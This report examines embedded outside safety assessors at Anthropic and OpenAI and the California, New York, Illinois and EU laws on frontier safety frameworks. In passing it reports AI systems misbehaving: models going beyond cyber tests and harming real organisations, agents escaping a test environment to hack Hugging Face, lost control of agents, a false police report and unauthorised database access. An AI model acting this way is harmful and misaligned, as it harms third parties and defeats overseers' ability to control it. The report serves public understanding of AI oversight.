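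Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it seems less exposed to financial pressure than a small consultancy would be.

Personal ties are harder to rule out. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers no. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants.

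METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company's models may have crossed a threshold, which counts against the idea that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic does. A more distant reviewer might still have been harsher, but few people outside this small field know enough to do the work. Adding a second assessor with different ties would help more than a stricter rule that excluded most of the experts.

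Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The essay also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not give it the same weight as an independent assessment.

### Redactions and delays

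Anthropic's terms for METR have become less restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic did not veto it, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

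Even without a veto, a company can use redactions to remove much of an assessor's evidence. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

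Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence was removed, but they cannot check how METR interpreted that evidence, which is where its judgement mattered most.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both disclose how redactions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to do so as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard, which should make assessments easier to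 compare.

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models seems to harm the public most. Transluce is examining at least one such model. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not learn of the most serious finding if it concerns an unreleased model.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a flaw in a monitoring system, because publishing it early could help people or models exploit it. But even a short delay may be too long if the finding is about whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model could replace the one Apollo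 starts with before its four-month assessment ends.

### Disputes and withdrawal of access

OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent body overseeing safety and security in model development and release. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

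Transluce's published terms do not cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Gyges argues that METR's position at Anthropic is equally insecure, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei made the original commitment unilaterally, so no regulator or contract with the public backs it. An assessor that lost its access could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company but not restore the access.

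### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors. The Associated Press reported both accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

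The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside assessor can still share information in a way that breaks the rules, and a company can enforce a genuine rule so harshly that other employees stop talking. Outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair without seeing the messages and the policy. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say are likely to say less.

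This makes the terms for Apollo's conversations with staff more important. A list of approved employees protects the people on it, who know they are allowed to talk. But management can also see from the list who the assessors' sources are likely to be, and the list doesn't help an employee who has noticed a problem but isn't on it. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions of the new programme unacceptable.

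### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models. Anthropic has said that both test its systems on an ongoing basis, and it values their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and other areas of national security. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both bodies, and that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as final release candidates.

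| Model | Government tester | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | The British and American institutes, by OpenAI's account | Findings that OpenAI chose to include in its system card |
| Gemini 2.5 | The British institute | Google's confirmation that testing took place |
| GPT-5.6 | The British institute | Universal jailbreaks for cyber abilities, found within hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The British institute | An incident report in August and a further investigation in October |
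| GPT-6 Astra | The British institute | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs of a simulated exercise |

CAISI's results are harder to follow from one model to the next. OpenAI says it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to the company being tested. A government report on each model, using the same tests each time, would make releases much easier to compare.

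In the British institute's test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its usual cyber safeguards off and real internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is.

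That change makes testing safer but prevents comparison with later models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 percent of runs and Astra in 12 percent, but Astra only appeared to have internet access, so its lower rate does not show that it behaves better.

### Whether assessors can compel a change

None of the outside assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI has the power to stop a release, but they can persuade the companies to make changes. Anthropic planned changes to the public version of the February Risk Report after METR criticized the report, and OpenAI supplied an updated GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported weak refusals. Both corrections took fairly little effort and left the companies' plans intact.

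Persuasion had less effect on a question with greater consequences for Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published its view that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's research threshold. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model that it had concluded did not cross the threshold. Anthropic was entitled to disagree with METR, and METR had accepted that the risk from the July models was low. But Anthropic had the final say on a question that its own obligations depended on.

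Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. For now, METR can report a problem at Anthropic but cannot order the company to fix it.

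## Laws on safety frameworks in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, nobody outside the company could enforce it. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine if they don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for many of the same companies.

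| Law | Start | Who must comply | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Within 72 hours | No annual audit required |
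| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Required | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions |

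The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's main addition is its audit requirement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first in any state.

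### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

The developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card is enough if it summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

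These rules would have settled some of the disputes of 2025. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Google could not have postponed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview, and xAI could not have published its card for Grok 4 six weeks late. The law is less clear about variants such as GPT-5.4 Pro, because an existing model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and the developer explains in its own framework how it determines whether a model meets that standard.

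A developer that makes a material modification to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define a material modification. The deadline also lets a company change a rule and release a model under it before publishing the change. This could happen at the current pace of releases, since Anthropic sometimes released new models less than a month apart in 2026.

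The law is stricter than some frameworks about risks from information that is already public. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes them only if people can get the information from something other than a general-purpose AI model. Under the law, a developer therefore can't dismiss the help its model gives to weapon-makers because a competitor's model gives the same help. This avoids the moving baseline problem in the definition, although developers still write their own thresholds.

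### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose one company promises to delay any model if more than 5 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". Both then release models on which 8 percent of attempts succeed. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their models are equally easy to misuse. The first company therefore has a legal reason to remove the number from its framework.

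xAI's old limit on dishonesty shows how this could work in practice. SB 53 was not yet in force when the company released a coding model that exceeded the limit in 2025, but the same decision in early 2026 could have exposed it to a fine. xAI dropped the number in June 2026, though the law may have had nothing to do with it.

The wider record shows no sharp move towards weaker wording. In five revisions before 2026, developers weakened, removed or relocated an average of 68 percent of the existing commitments they materially changed, based on Zhu's figures. In six revisions since then, the average was 65 percent. These figures leave out an early xAI revision with only one change. The sample is small, and companies may have started drafting with the law in mind before it took effect. But the incentive to weaken wording is probably weak anyway, because a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent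 of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

The law also limits how vague a framework can be. A company must address all ten subjects, and it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Frameworks are also public, so customers and scorers such as SaferAI can mark down a vague one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for letting companies write their own rules. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that makes this choice easier. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. Many tests from 2023 are now useless, and a fixed numerical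 rule from that year might well be too.

This argument depends on verification, which is the weaker half of the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential.

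### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent test of the duty to comply came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

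OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

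The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The framework's text seems to support the critics' reading. Version 2 links these safeguards to High cyber ability and wide use inside the company. It sets no threshold for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had moved to its research category. A binding safeguard would therefore depend, on OpenAI's reading, on an ability that the framework does not define. OpenAI may have intended this from the start, but it told the public only when it released the model.

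Good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant, and unclear drafting could help the company. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

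Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. Companies can even change their safety plans, provided they are honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending one sentence of its framework before the launch and publishing a short justification.

### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

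Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, the company commits in the framework to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, and the wording of this commitment is almost the same as the law's.

A company's voluntary policy and its legal framework can differ in what they cover. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. Anthropic still has to address these dangers in its legal framework, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. It also moved its commitments on security audits to the legal framework. Someone who reads only the voluntary policy could therefore think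 that the company has dropped promises it still makes. The legal framework doesn't cover the Risk Reports or the conditions for delaying a model.

It is also unclear which promises the state can enforce. If only the compliance document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating its duty to comply with its framework. But the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that both documents qualify.

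The ban on misleading statements applies wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that a safeguard was running when it knew otherwise, it could face a penalty even if a different document counts as its framework. It would be much harder to penalize the company for abandoning a plan that was sincere when written. OpenAI has had the same two-document arrangement since May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. Both companies could reduce confusion by marking which commitments they consider legally binding.

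### Incidents that the law did not cover

California defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

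The July break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to write rules from the final version of SB 53. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes, which the Legislature then has to pass.

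In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would probably have covered the hack of Hugging Face. It alone would not have covered the damage to OpenAI's own research systems, but the company also asked for stronger protection of internal controls.

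A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident about seven months after it happened, so even a 24-hour rule would not have required a report until August.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to an outside assessor such as METR. This part of the law therefore gives little protection to a researcher in the position Korbak describes.

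### California's suit against OpenAI

California was able to act on the break-in without SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the law on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, but not SB 53.

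Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

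OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem of misaligned model activity and that the state was targeting an issue faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support the claim that other labs face the issue. But a company can still be at fault for failing to prevent a common problem, and the fact that the problem is common does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

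The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. Vague wording offers no protection against the nuisance claim, which is about endangering the public. If the state wins on nuisance, developers will have a reason to take care however they word their safety frameworks. Both claims are still allegations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them at trial.

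In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, but *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) asks for a court order under the older Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits cite unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and Claude's false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents.

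### Adding outside checks in California

Legislators have begun to add the missing verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of auditors with state credentials. If an audited company is later sued over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence, starting in 2029.

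On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend whether to require independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November. New requirements may still take time, because most California bills take effect the following January, and a bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner.

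After SB 53's first year, Ziosi and co-authors consider it a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law's effect depends heavily on decisions the state has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be. Requiring a lot of detail would do much to discourage vague promises. Three people credited on the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in those decisions: one to the California office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

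### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in Europe. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

Signatories write a safety and security framework, as in California, but they must send it and each update to the European Commission's AI Office. Each update must come with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Before releasing a model, signatories send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

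The office therefore sees more than California does, but the public may see less because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. This protects sensitive details, but outsiders need the full text of each version to check whether a company has weakened a commitment.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. A fine that large gives a company a much stronger reason to comply than California's $1 million does, and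 a stronger reason to word its promises carefully.

### Federal access before release

At the federal level, President Donald Trump instead ordered a "voluntary framework" in June 2026, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

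Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to get approval before a launch, even if no rule requires it. Unlike a true licensing system, the order does not forbid releases without a permit. The comparison is still fair for the largest developers, because the government has shown that it can take a model off the market.

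A formal licence would at least come with published criteria. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to successive models and competing companies. In California, by contrast, the rules are public, but SB 53 gives the state no power to approve or block a release.

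The federal government could also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.
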